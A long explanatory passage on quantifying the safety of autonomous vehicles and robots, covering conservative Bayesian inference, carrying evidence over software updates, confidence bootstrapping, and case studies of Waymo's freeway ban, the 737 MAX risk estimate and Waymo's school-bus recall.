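A small suspicion of clustering can have a large effect. The table below applies their approach to the assessor who is 90% confident that the car is ten times safer than human drivers. It shows the lowest justified confidence that the car is at least as safe as they are.

| Miles without a death | No suspicion of clustering | 1% suspicion | 5% suspicion |
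|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 200 million | 98% | 97% | 93% |
| 1 billion | Over 99.9% | 97% | 86% |
| 3 billion | Over 99.9% | 77% | 41% |

With a 5% suspicion, the assessor never reaches 95% confidence, and confidence falls as the clean record gets longer. A car that only just met the goal would cause about three deaths in 3 billion miles. No deaths over that distance would be surprising even for that car, so the assessor increasingly suspects a problem with the record, such as unusually easy conditions or unrecorded deaths.

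A few failures can remove this suspicion, because a system that has both failed and succeeded can't be one that always does the same thing. This rules out the most extreme form of clustering. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), confidence can approach certainty after a very long record with a few failures, but falls towards zero after an equally long clean record. At first, though, a record with failures has to be much longer than a clean one to reach the same confidence, and consecutive failures require more driving than isolated ones.

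An operator with an unexpectedly clean record should look for problems that could explain it. It could compare its logs with insurance claims, or stage harmless failures on a test track to check that the logging system records them. It could also check that the fleet has driven a representative amount in rain, darkness and heavy traffic. This evidence directly lowers the suspicion of clustering, which more clean driving cannot do.

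The decline also depends on assuming that the system can't be perfect. A simple shutdown system for a nuclear reactor might have no faults at all, which would explain an endless record without failures. Salako and Zhao find that when perfection is possible, confidence keeps rising but levels off below certainty. In their example, a reactor system that can't be perfect passes 100,000 tests without failing. If the tests are independent, the 99% upper bound on its failure probability is about one in 21,000. Allowing a 0.35% chance of clustering raises the bound to one in ten.

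These are worst cases, so a reasonable assessor may well be more confident than the figures in the table. But they show that someone who reports 99.9% confidence after a billion miles without a failure is relying as much on the assumption that those miles are independent as on the number of miles.

### When the log omits the type of failure

Salako and Muhammad calculated how much an assessor's confidence in their driverless-car monitor depends on knowing whether the monitor intervened for no reason or let a dangerous manoeuvre through. In their calculation, the assessor is 90% confident that the monitor meets a goal of about one failure of either type per 9 billion decisions.

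Not knowing the type of failure makes no difference as long as the monitor never fails, but it can matter a great deal after one failure. Suppose the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then fails once. An assessor who knows only that it failed needs roughly 10 billion more correct decisions to regain the earlier 95% confidence. An assessor who also knows the type of failure needs about 10 trillion, a thousand times as many.

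Suppose a safety monitor fails by letting a dangerous manoeuvre through. The assessor had evidence that the monitor rarely fails overall, but perhaps none about this type of failure. A good monitor might almost never fail this way, and fail only by intervening unnecessarily. If so, the failure is strong evidence that this monitor is not a good one. If the log records failures but not their type, the assessor cannot draw that conclusion, because the failure might have been an unnecessary intervention.

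If the assessor thinks a good monitor might never make this type of error, confidence drops to zero and no number of correct decisions restores it. With the coarse log, the same assessor would calculate that a finite number of correct decisions is enough, and might approve the monitor. The most pessimistic prior doesn't prevent this mistake, because CBI's result is conservative only relative to the information the assessor supplies.

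If the type of each failure can't be recovered, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible combination of types and using the lowest. Two failures could be two unnecessary interventions, two missed dangers, or one of each. This method is safe but can give very low confidence, so recording the type from the start is much better. The thousandfold difference comes from an extremely long record, and shorter records give a smaller difference.

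### Separating the operating conditions

A single failure rate also hides the difference between easy and difficult miles. Popov objects that both RAND's method and CBI treat a mile on a quiet motorway and a mile in city traffic as the same evidence. His alternative divides the ODD into separate operating conditions and estimates two things for each: how often the car drives in it, and how likely an accident is there. The overall rate is the sum of

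share of miles in the condition × accident rate in the condition.

New data update the two estimates separately. Miles driven change the estimated shares, whether or not accidents occur. Miles and accidents in one condition change the estimated accident rate for that condition only.

Popov (2025), in *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)*, gives an invented example with five conditions and accident rates far higher than those of real cars. One of the cars drives 100 miles without an accident, but it spends 45 of them in the most dangerous condition. Working through the update for the expected values gives these results:

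| Condition | Share of miles, before | Share, after | Accidents per 1,000 miles, before | Accidents, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 27.5% | 6.6 | 5.8 |
| 2 | 10% | 20% | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 40% | 23.5% | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 30% | 19.5% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 10% | 9.5% | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Overall | | | 2.3 | 3.0 |

Driving without an accident slightly lowers the estimated accident rate in every condition. But the estimated overall rate rises by about 30%, because the car drives in dangerous conditions much more often than expected. With a single-rate model, the estimate could only have fallen.

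The division also gives a sensible way to pool data from different cars. Combining the example car's own mix of conditions with accident rates from the whole fleet of five, which drove 500 miles without an accident, would give an estimate of 2.6 accidents per 1,000 miles for that car. The manufacturer could use the same method to find cars driven mostly in dangerous conditions and warn their owners, without recalling every car.

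Popov reports that conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) gave slightly more optimistic results than his model in the example without accidents, which seems to contradict its name. Salako and Muhammad reply that CBI is guaranteed to give the most pessimistic answer only for a given model and set of data. If the assessor includes the operating conditions in the model, the guarantee covers them too. Both sides are right, but the practical lesson from Popov's result is that an assessor who ignores known differences between conditions can't assume CBI's answer is conservative.

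One weakness of Popov's model is that it needs a complete prior for every condition. Five conditions require 15 numbers, whereas CBI needs two or three. Strigini (2021) warns that such detailed models help designers understand a system but require accurate knowledge of too many things to be trustworthy for prediction. Popov looked for a real data set to test the method, but the American, British and German accident databases he examined lacked the necessary detail. An operator could supply it, since its cars already record where and when they drive.

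For a claim about deaths, the data can probably support a breakdown into only a few broad driving conditions. Dividing two fatal crashes among 20 conditions would leave at least 18 with no deaths and very few miles. It makes more sense to separate only conditions that differ greatly in risk, such as city streets and motorways, especially if the fleet's mix of driving is changing.

### The objection that priors are subjective

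A regulator may object that c is only an opinion. Raising c from 50% to 90% cuts the required mileage from 300 million to 76 million, so a company that wants approval has an interest in the higher value. RAND's method seems fairer because it doesn't rely on opinions.

Defenders of CBI can reply that RAND's method also depends on judgement, because someone has to decide that the miles are independent, that the rate is constant, and which deaths count. Its result also matches that of a uniform prior, which nobody believes, since it implies a 99% chance that the car kills someone more often than once every 100 miles. An assessment that leaves out the engineering evidence isn't neutral, because it treats a carefully verified car and a carelessly built prototype as equally likely to be safe.

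CBI also limits the role of opinion. The assessor has to defend two or three numbers in public, and the method assumes the worst about everything else. In an ordinary Bayesian assessment, much of the opinion is hidden in the shape of the prior distribution, which the analyst may have chosen because it made the mathematics easy.

This answers the objection that CBI is arbitrary, but c may still be wrong. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still have to work out how to support prior beliefs strong enough for the safety levels people want from driverless cars. Until they do, a regulator could work backwards to find how confident someone would have to be beforehand for the claim to pass. If a fleet has driven 100 million miles with no deaths, they would have to be 88% confident that the car is ten times safer than human drivers. With the same record over 200 million miles, they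 would have to be 73% confident. The regulator can then judge whether the safety case justifies that much confidence, without accepting the company's own number.

The company should still record its confidence as a number, with its reasons, before the driving starts, so that regulators can later check how often such confidence was justified.

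## When the software or the place of use changes

If a driverless car company's vehicles travel a hundred million miles without a death, that is evidence of how safe the software they ran is on the roads they used. The old failure rate may no longer apply once the company updates the software or opens in another city. Companies often do both, so they need a way to decide how much of their record still counts.

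Some records survive a change better than others. Suppose the grocery firm retrains its robots' detector and later opens in a second town:

| Record | After retraining the detector | In the second town |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds of cars at crossings | Still valid | Not valid, because roads and drivers differ |
| Braking distance of the robot | Still valid if the brakes and their control software are the same | Valid on similar surfaces |
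| Distance at which the robot first detects a car | Not valid | Partly valid, depending on light, weather and parked vehicles |

The injury rate depends on all three, so either change casts doubt on it. The firm can still run the new detector on old sensor recordings and count the cars it misses. This tests the new software in familiar conditions, but it can't show how drivers would have reacted to a robot that behaved differently.

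### Proven in use

Engineers call an argument from a product's past record a "proven in use" argument. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems, accepts such evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions of use, as Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) explain in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*. The required operating time follows the rule of three, so a company needs 300 million hours without a dangerous failure to claim, with 95% confidence, a rate below one per 100 million hours. The least demanding of the standard's four safety levels requires 300,000 hours.

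ISO 26262, the car industry standard, allows some changes if analysis shows that they don't affect safety. The worked example in ISO (2012), a guideline to the standard, defines the part to be reused, analyses what has changed, and then gives targets for hours of operation without an incident that could have compromised safety. The target depends on the part's integrity level, which runs from A (least critical) to D. It is 12 million hours for level A, 120 million for levels B and C, and 1.2 billion for level D. These figures give only 70% confidence, because a part that fails on average once per billion hours would still have a 30% chance of completing 1.2 billion hours without a failure.

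At an assumed average of 15 mph, Waymo's 271.3 million rider-only miles took about 18 million hours, or 1.5% of the level D target. Waymo used many software versions over those hours. If 3,800 cars each drove 12 hours a day and the company replaced the software every two months, each version would accumulate about 2.7 million hours, less than a quarter of the target for level A.

Hours logged before a model is retrained rarely count as evidence for the new version, even if the fleet is large enough. Analysts can trace which functions depend on a corrected line of conventional code, but retraining can change millions of numerical weights at once, and nobody can trace the effect of each one. A detector retrained to recognise more scooters might miss more pushchairs. Analysts therefore can't rule out an effect on safety, so the count of hours restarts from zero.

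Salako and colleagues suggest that the conditions in IEC 61508 may be too strict. A small change can make a system much less reliable, but this is rare, so the old record is still relevant, though it is hard to say how much less relevant than before. Aghazadeh Chakherlou writes in *A Contribution to Probabilistic Dependability Assessment* (2024) that the guidelines that allow such evidence don't specify how much weight to give it, which can lead to over-optimistic claims.

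### Discard, pool or discount

Suppose the old version of a driverless car's software had eight airbag crashes in 40 million miles. The new version has had two in 2 million miles. An analyst could treat the old miles in three ways:

| Treatment of the old miles | Estimated crashes per million miles |
|---|---|
| Discard them | 1.0 |
| Pool them with the new miles | 0.24 |
| Count each as a tenth of a new mile | 0.47 |

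Discarding the old miles leaves a 95% interval of 0.12 to 3.6, which is too wide to be much use. Pooling all the miles gives a more precise estimate, but mostly of the old software, because the old miles outnumber the new ones by 20 to 1. It would also hide that the new version has crashed five times as often per mile. If the versions were equally safe, there would be about an 8% chance of at least two of the ten crashes falling in the new version's miles. That is a good reason to slow the update's release and read both crash reports, though it doesn't prove that the update did harm.

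The result of discounting depends on the weight given to old miles, so the choice of one tenth needs a justification. Counting each old mile as half a new one would give 0.27 instead of 0.47. An analyst who can choose the weight after seeing the crashes can pick one that gives the result they want.

*On reliability assessment when a software based system is replaced* (Littlewood and colleagues, 2019) shows that using what the company knew about the old version as the prior for the new one can be too optimistic, even if the new version is certain to be better. For example, suppose the assessors were 90% sure that the old software failed once per million miles, and thought there was a 10% chance that it failed 100 times per million. If the higher rate was the true one, an update reduces it to ten per million. The new version then drives 100,000 miles without a failure. Assessors who kept the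 old prior would almost rule out the higher rate, because software that failed 100 times per million miles would have about a 0.005% chance of driving that far without a failure. At ten failures per million the chance is about 37%, so they should still take the possibility of that rate seriously.

Under the old prior, this result practically rules out the higher rate of 100 failures per million miles, and the expected rate is 1.0. But after the update the higher rate is 10, and software that fails that often would pass the same short test 37% of the time. With the correct prior, there is still a 4% chance that the new version is this bad, and the expected rate is 1.4.

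### Confidence that the change did no harm

Researchers at City, University of London, replace the arbitrary weight with a probability that an assessor can defend. This probability, φ, is the confidence that the new situation is no worse than the old one. A company could base φ on its own history. If 5 of its last 100 comparable updates had made the software less safe, φ would be about 95%.

The reason for believing that a new system is no worse than the old one matters as much as the degree of confidence. Salako and colleagues describe several kinds of argument for this belief. If engineers add an independent monitor that can only stop the machine, the new system should fail dangerously only in situations where the old one did too, however good or bad the old one was. Even this argument needs checking, because an unnecessary stop can also hurt people. If engineers instead replace the whole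 system with one built by better methods, they know only that such systems are usually better.

In the second case, a good record for the old system can eventually count against the new one. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) gives an example in which confidence in the new system rises as the old system accumulates uses without a failure, then falls after about 500 million. Confidence falls because a record that long suggests the old system was an unusually good product of the older methods, and its replacement may not match it.

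The problem disappears under a stronger condition, called unconditional improvement, in which the assessor has confidence φ that the new system's failure rate is no higher than the old system's, whatever the old rate is. More good experience with the old system then always helps, up to a limit. With an endless record for the old system, the lowest justified confidence in the new one is given by the conservative Bayesian formula, with φ in place of the assessor's starting confidence. An assessor who was 50% confident that a car was ten times safer than human drivers needed 300 million miles without a death to claim that it was at least as safe as they are. A long enough record for the previous version can reduce the miles needed from the new version to 76 million if φ is 90%, and to zero if φ is 95%.

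Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues mention that last possibility as a theoretical one, and a regulator should be wary of it. If each update independently has a 95% chance of doing no harm, the chance that 20 updates all do no harm is only about 36%. The method covers one change and hasn't yet been extended to a series of changes. It also doesn't apply to an update meant to make the car faster or smoother, since there may be no reason to think such a change improves safety.

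The same reasoning can cover a change of place or season. In the winter-to-summer example of Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter, partly because it has fewer adverse scenarios. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, adding 1,000 failure-free winter ones raises confidence in the safety claim from 84% to 90%. They equate the 1,000 winter scenarios with about 120 summer ones. The same rise would take about 550 more summer scenarios under the conservative Bayesian formula, so the equivalence may depend on the point at which it is calculated. The argument does not work in reverse, because safe driving in summer gives no comparable reason to expect winter to be no worse.

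For very simple systems, an assessor can start from confidence that the software has no dangerous faults. Suppose long use has made the assessor 98% sure of this for an emergency-stop function, and analysis gives 95% confidence that an update added no fault. The updated function is then fault-free with a probability of at least 0.98 × 0.95, or 93%. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini (2024), in *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability*, develop a conservative version of this argument and find that operating experience from before the change helps most while there is still little experience from after it. The argument doesn't work for a learned pedestrian detector, because nobody believes that such a detector never makes a mistake.

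### Confidence bootstrapping

If too little of the old record carries over, a company can limit the new operation to what the evidence supports and expand from there. Aircraft makers do something similar. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) puts the Airbus A320's flight tests before certification at perhaps a thousand, compared with the more than 62 million flights A320s had made by the time of the paper. It argues that certification needs to provide confidence only in the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. Those months then provide evidence for the next six, when the fleet is larger.

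Bishop and colleagues call this "confidence bootstrapping" and calculate how fast the fleet can grow. In their example, the developers are 80% confident that a car is safe enough for accidents to be negligible during a short trial. They want at least a 90% chance of getting through each further stage without an accident. The next stage can then be up to three times as long as all the operation so far.

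The factor of three comes from assuming the worst about the remaining 20%. A car with a very dangerous fault would probably have crashed already, and one with a very mild fault probably won't crash in the next stage. The worst case lies between them, and is a fault with a 61% chance of having caused no accident so far. Given the clean record, the probability that the car has this fault is

0.2 × 0.61 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.61) ≈ 13%.

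The chance that the fault causes an accident in a stage three times as long is 1 − 0.61³, or 77%. Multiplying the two gives a risk of about 10%.

Suppose developers run one car for a month, then three cars for a month, then nine. After these 13 vehicle-months without an accident, they can justify three times as many again, or 39, which would keep the nine cars on the road for 4.3 months. A growing fleet uses up this allowance sooner. A company that adds cars at a constant rate for a year can justify only one more year at that rate, while a fleet of constant size could justify three. In another example, where developers can justify five times the past driving, doubling production after five years cuts the justified period from 7.2 years to 5.8.

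In the first month, there is no earlier operation to use as evidence. If a faulty car were bound to crash at once, the risk would be the full 20%, and someone has to accept that risk before the trial starts. Strigini recommends a weaker "backup" claim that would hold even if the main one were wrong. For example, if the developers could show that even a faulty car would have at most a 1% chance of an accident in its first month, the initial risk would fall to 0.2%. A low speed limit or a trained driver could support such a claim.

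The method assumes that the car and its use stay the same, and that the trial includes the conditions the larger fleet will meet, though one test car can't sample every district of a city. It also assumes no accidents, because a single one removes all the confidence gained from the trial. It therefore suits a crane in a factory, which should never have an accident, or the early months of a robotaxi service, but not a large robotaxi fleet, which will eventually have accidents even if it is acceptably safe.

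Frequent updates are a more immediate problem for robotaxis. If each update restarts the calculation, the fleet may never be allowed to grow. Bishop and colleagues would let the record carry over if the company convincingly shows that an update doesn't reduce safety. However, they had not yet combined bootstrapping with the methods for calculating how much carries over.

### California's freeway ban

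Waymo's move onto freeways shows why a long record in one setting can be poor evidence about another. The company had opened freeways to its cars in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. A DMV spokesperson told KQED that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026).

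Three Waymo cars had entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. Another appeared to try to get past a traffic break, in which a police car holds back the traffic behind it. The DMV had already imposed restrictions after similar incidents on 18 May, and in June Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars to keep them out of freeway construction zones, according to a TechCrunch report that KQED links to. The November order will stay in force until Waymo shows that its corrective action works.

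Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere, although the order covers only California. According to EconoTimes in *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026), the company said it would continue testing with trained specialists. On 19 November it filed two voluntary recalls with NHTSA, one for vehicles entering closed freeway lanes and one for problems at junctions where a person directs traffic. The Machine Record, which relies on press reports for this case, cites one that puts the number of vehicles at 3,871. Waymo said nobody had reported a collision or injury connected with the closed lanes. In late November it was still developing a remedy for the closed-lane problem but had reportedly already installed an update for the junction problem.

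Crash statistics could hardly have given a warning. Suppose a fleet has driven 2 million freeway miles without a serious crash (a made-up distance). By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on its serious crash rate is

3/2 million = 1.5 per million miles.

The human benchmark for Waymo's streets is about 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, so the bound is seven times too high to show that the cars match human drivers. Lowering it enough would take 14 million miles without a serious crash. Showing a match on freeways would probably take more, because human drivers have fewer injury crashes per mile there. Adding the 271.3 million street miles would produce an impressive rate, but less than 1% of the total miles would be on freeways.

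Miles are also the wrong unit for this hazard, because exposure depends on how many lane closures the cars pass. The number of incidents is uncertain too. The DMV's statement to KQED describes three cars entering one closure, whereas The Machine Record says the cars did so on separate occasions. The difference matters because three independent mistakes would suggest a more widespread problem than three cars making the same mistake at the same cones, which is close to a single failure with a common cause.

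The ban seems justified even though the DMV's statement doesn't compare Waymo's cars with human drivers, who also drive into roadworks, and so doesn't show that the cars are worse. The incidents had recurred after corrective action, which is strong evidence that the company didn't yet understand the problem, and a car travelling at freeway speed among people on foot could kill several of them.

### Judging a change before it goes live

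A company should begin by listing what differs and finding the claims in its safety case that depend on each difference. For each claim, it can then decide which evidence carries over. For a robotaxi service that is about to add freeways, part of the list might look like this:

| What differs | Claim that depends on it | What carries over | What needs new evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | The car can stop for anything it detects | Range of the sensors | Detection far enough ahead at 65 mph |
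| Lane closures | The car stays out of closed lanes | Recognition of single cones | Recognition of a long line of cones that gradually closes a lane |
| Police control | The car follows human directions | Some data on police at junctions | Response to a traffic break |
| Places to stop | The car can stop safely if something fails | Detection of the failure | Reaching a hard shoulder, or coping without one |

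The first row shows how a claim can fail with no change in the software. If a car slows by 6 metres per second every second, it needs about 10 metres to stop from 25 mph and 70 metres from 65 mph, not counting reaction time. Sensors that reliably detect a person up to 60 metres away therefore leave plenty of margin on a city street but too little on a freeway. The car's record on city streets would be excellent whether or not its sensors could detect people far enough away for freeway driving.

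For a software update, the list should start with the functions the update could affect, which for a retrained model may be everything downstream of it. The company can run the old and new versions at the same time on similar routes, so that differences in weather and traffic don't distort the comparison. Before it sees any results, it should also write down how confident it is that the change does no harm, and why.

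The remaining doubt determines how much exposure to allow. Suppose the company has repaired its handling of lane closures, and the repaired cars have passed 100 closures with trained drivers who never had to intervene. It wants at least a 90% chance of getting through each further stage without entering a closed lane. The same calculation as for the nine test cars gives these limits:

| Stage | Closures allowed if 80% confident in the repair beforehand | Closures allowed if 50% confident |
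|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 46 |
| 2 | 1,200 | 67 |
| 3 | 4,800 | 98 |

After a failed repair, 50% is easier to defend than 80%. At 50%, the first stage would last less than five nights if the company expects its cars to pass ten closures a night. The company would then have to stop and review the recordings before starting the next stage. A single incursion would end the expansion.

The company could lower the risk by routing cars around closures that the road authority has announced. But closures that the cars avoid don't count towards the total, and the cars would still meet unannounced ones. If another update arrives halfway through a stage, the company has to either show that the update can't make the cars worse at handling closures or restart the count.

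## Revising the safety case and checking that a fix worked

When an incident or a violated threshold contradicts a safety case, the company has to find every claim that the event puts in doubt, decide whether its machines can keep running in the meantime, repair them, check that the repair worked, and rewrite whatever no longer holds in the safety case. Waymo's repair for cars that drove past stopped school buses is the best public example, because NHTSA has published filings on it from the first investigation to a second one a year later.

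### From an incident to a revised claim

The grocery firm's safety case assumes that no car at its crossings goes faster than 40 km/h. If a robot logs one at 50 km/h, an engineer should record this as a defeater, naming the assumption and the evidence against it. Sub-claim B, that the robot reaches the far side before any vehicle arrives, loses support until someone resolves the defeater, and so does the top claim.

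The engineer should also ask why the firm believed the assumption. If someone copied the figure from a speed-limit sign, every other speed in the safety case that came from a sign is doubtful. If a machine fails in a situation it handled in testing, the test has a weakness, and other claims may rely on that test.

The firm can resolve the defeater in four ways:

- Rebut it. The speed log may be wrong, for example because the tracking software confused two cars.
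- Change the machine. A car at 50 km/h covers 69 metres in the 5 seconds that a crossing takes, so sensors that reliably detect cars at 70 metres would support the claim up to that speed.
- Restrict its use. With detection at 60 metres, the robot has 4.3 seconds before the car arrives, so the firm could keep it to narrower roads.
- Weaken the claim. The firm might claim only that the robot gets across in time at 999 crossings out of 1,000.

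Weakening the claim is legitimate only if the higher-level claims that depend on it still hold, though it is tempting because it needs no engineering. At 20,000 crossings a week, a rate of one bad crossing in 1,000 means 20 bad crossings a week. If one in 200 of those injures somebody, the firm should expect an injury every ten weeks. That is five injuries per million crossings, and the firm's limit is one.

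The entry also needs an owner, a deadline, any temporary restriction, and a condition for closing it. The firm should write the closing condition before it starts the repair, because afterwards everyone involved will want the repair to have worked.

### Updating confidence with subjective logic

One fast car disproves the assumption about speed. Other results, such as one late detection among many good ones, are weaker evidence against a claim, so an engineer may want to lower confidence in it without rejecting it. Kelly and co-authors propose doing this with subjective logic, a way of calculating with beliefs that distinguishes a lack of evidence from evidence against a claim.

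Each claim gets an "opinion" made up of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to one. With r observations in favour of the claim and s against it,

belief = r/(r + s + 2), disbelief = s/(r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2).

With no observations, the opinion is all uncertainty. The 2 is a conventional weight that controls how fast the uncertainty shrinks as observations accumulate. To get a single probability, an analyst can multiply the uncertainty by a "base rate", usually one half, and add the result to the belief.

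Suppose the claim is that the robot detects approaching cars early enough, and the robot did so in all 38 trial crossings. The belief is 38/40 = 0.95, the uncertainty is 0.05, and the single probability is 0.975. Once the robot is in service, a safety performance indicator (SPI) collects results in windows of ten crossings, and each window updates the claim in two steps.

The first step adds the window's results to the old ones. If one of the ten detections was late, the total is 47 good and one late, and belief falls only slightly, to 47/50 = 0.94. The second step applies a penalty by moving belief to disbelief in proportion to the disbelief in the SPI. The opinion based on the window alone has a disbelief of 1/12. If that is the share moved, the penalty is 0.94 × 1/12 ≈ 0.08, and belief drops to 0.86.

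| Result of the next ten crossings | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the window | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 |
| No late detections | 0.96 | 0 | 0.04 |
| One late detection | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Two late detections | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.04 |

After one late detection, belief takes nine clean windows, or 90 crossings, to return to 0.95. Kelly and co-authors intend this asymmetry because they regard a violation as an urgent signal and a clean window as weak evidence. They accept that the result is no longer a proper Bayesian update.

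The method was tested in a simulator on the traffic-cone detector described earlier. Belief in the detector fell when cones hid one another from the camera, then slowly recovered. A short night-time run left more uncertainty because it produced little data. An operator could base rules on these numbers, such as calling in an engineer when disbelief passes a set level, and an auditor could trace every change back to the data that caused it.

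The numbers are easy to misread, though, because the formula doesn't include the level of performance that the safety case requires. In the cone example, the detector found 2,334 cones in testing and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956 in the claim about its performance. That is roughly the share of cones it found. If the safety case required it to find 99%, about 24 misses would have been acceptable, and 106 would be strong evidence that the claim is false, but the belief would still be 0.956.

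The result also depends on how the analyst divides the data. Suppose the robot makes 100 more crossings with one late detection. Belief ends at 0.97 if the analyst treats them as a single window, but if they are split into ten windows of ten, it ends at 0.95 when the late detection came in the first window and 0.90 when it came in the last. A late detection also lowers belief more when the robot has a longer record. If the robot had started with 998 good trials instead of 38, one late detection would cut belief from 0.998 to 0.91, and it would take 73 clean windows to get back even to 0.95.

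The method assumes that windows are independent, which is doubtful for successive video frames because they show almost the same scene. Kelly and co-authors leave this problem to future work. They suggest waiting for a drop to persist before acting on it, to avoid constantly changing plans. Waiting is sensible for a detector that misses an occasional cone, but one car driving past children getting off a bus should be enough to start an investigation. Subjective logic seems useful for finding which of several hundred claims needs attention first, but it would be a mistake to treat its output as the probability that a machine is safe.

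### Deciding whether to keep operating

While engineers look for the cause, someone has to decide whether the machines continue as before, continue under restrictions, or stop. The risk of continuing is approximately

incidents per week × weeks until the repair × chance of harm per incident.

Aviation regulators routinely make such estimates, and the best-known one was badly wrong. In October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people, after flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed its nose down. On 7 November, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an emergency directive on how crews should respond, FlightGlobal reports. FAA analysts then estimated the remaining risk using the agency's Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology. The FAA uses this process to decide whether a problem found in service makes an aircraft unsafe and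 to choose corrective actions, according to the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022).

After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, FAA analysts projected at least 15 more fatal crashes over the lifetime of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft if nobody fixed the flaw, according to Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019). Dow Jones' *FAA Knew Boeing’s 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights* (2019) gives the rate as one fatal crash every two or three years. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying. Five months after the first crash, another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, bringing the total deaths in the two crashes to 346.

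Steve Dickson, who later became head of the FAA, defended the decision to Congress, arguing that the agency had believed the emergency directive was enough, according to Aerospace America. This kind of argument is reasonable, because a fleet can often operate safely under a temporary measure until a repair is ready. The crashes were also projected to occur over decades, and Boeing expected to change the software much sooner.

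But the argument depends on how well the temporary measure works. AINonline's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reports that the FAA had concluded 99 crews out of 100 would follow the directive and react within ten seconds. If one crew in ten failed and the rest of the estimate stayed the same, the projection would be 150 crashes instead of 15. The service record was then too small to show how often crews would fail, but it was not reassuring. Two crews had encountered the fault, on consecutive flights of the same aircraft, and only the first had recovered.

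The second crash was also evidence against the estimate, which was one crash every two or three years for the whole fleet of 4,800 aircraft. If about a tenth of those aircraft were flying at the time, the estimate implies only about a 2% chance of a crash within five months. With one crew in ten failing, the chance would be about 16%. The FAA could have made this comparison before the second crash to see how high the risk would be if its assumption about crews was wrong.

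The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* reports that a National Academies panel made 13 recommendations for improving the FAA's risk assessment process, although the FAA declined to discuss the 2018 analysis with the panel. One gap the panel examined was how decision-makers should account for uncertainty. HSToday reports that the transportation department's inspector general asked the FAA to document how it decides whether to ground a fleet.

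A driverless car company has more options than an airline regulator. It can keep cars off certain streets, stop them at certain hours, and often go back to the previous software version. It should still write down the assumption that most affects the interim risk, and recalculate the risk with that assumption ten times worse.

### Waymo and the school buses

In every American state, drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's cars normally did so, and they also had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces a fault in how the cars handled school buses to a software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the system predicts what other road users will do. After the change, the software sometimes classified a waiting Waymo car as being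 in the bus's way, and the car drove on before the bus had switched off its lights or retracted its arm.

The feature for keeping out of the way predated the release, and the harmful behaviour came from the combination of that feature and the new predictions. A safety review that covered only the changed prediction code might therefore have missed the danger.

The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Waymo's field monitoring found the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on. The same day, a news outlet published video of a Waymo car in Atlanta that had stopped at a side street and then driven around the front of a school bus, close to students getting off (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, noting that the fleet was driving about two million miles a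 week and judging that "the likelihood of other prior similar incidents is high".

In October, Waymo's engineers looked into a rise in such events, found the behaviour and developed a fix. On 30 October the company's Field Safety Committee decided to release it outside the normal schedule. Waymo began installing it on 5 November and had updated all affected cars by 17 November, eight weeks after the first known case. The recall report links the fault to 12 traffic citations, the last on 14 November, and to no collisions.

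School buses in Austin, Texas, have cameras that film passing vehicles. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter of 20 November from the city's school district, reports 19 violations by Waymo's cars since the start of the school year. Five came after Waymo said in a letter of 5 November that software updates were in place. In one, a student had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, Waymo disagreed with the district's risk assessment and declined.

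The risk before the repair was fully installed depended on how often a violation seriously injures a child, which nobody knew. Austin was averaging 1.5 violations a week, so about four would be expected in the 18 days between the decision to release the repair and the end of its installation. At a made-up rate of one serious injury per 2,000 violations, the chance of such an injury in Austin over those 18 days was about 0.2%. At one per 50, also made up, it was about 7%. Given that uncertainty about harm to children, a short restriction near school bus routes would have been the better choice. Another option was to return to the software used before the 20 August release, though that would also have undone whatever that release improved.

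On 24 November, Tanya Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo by email whether it had stopped operating at those hours, whether it had a suitable fix, and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall on 2 December, after reviewing how often human drivers pass school buses, and the company filed it on 10 December. All 3,067 recalled vehicles already had the new software, but the recall put a cause and a remedy on the public record, which NHTSA could later check.

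### What happened after the fix

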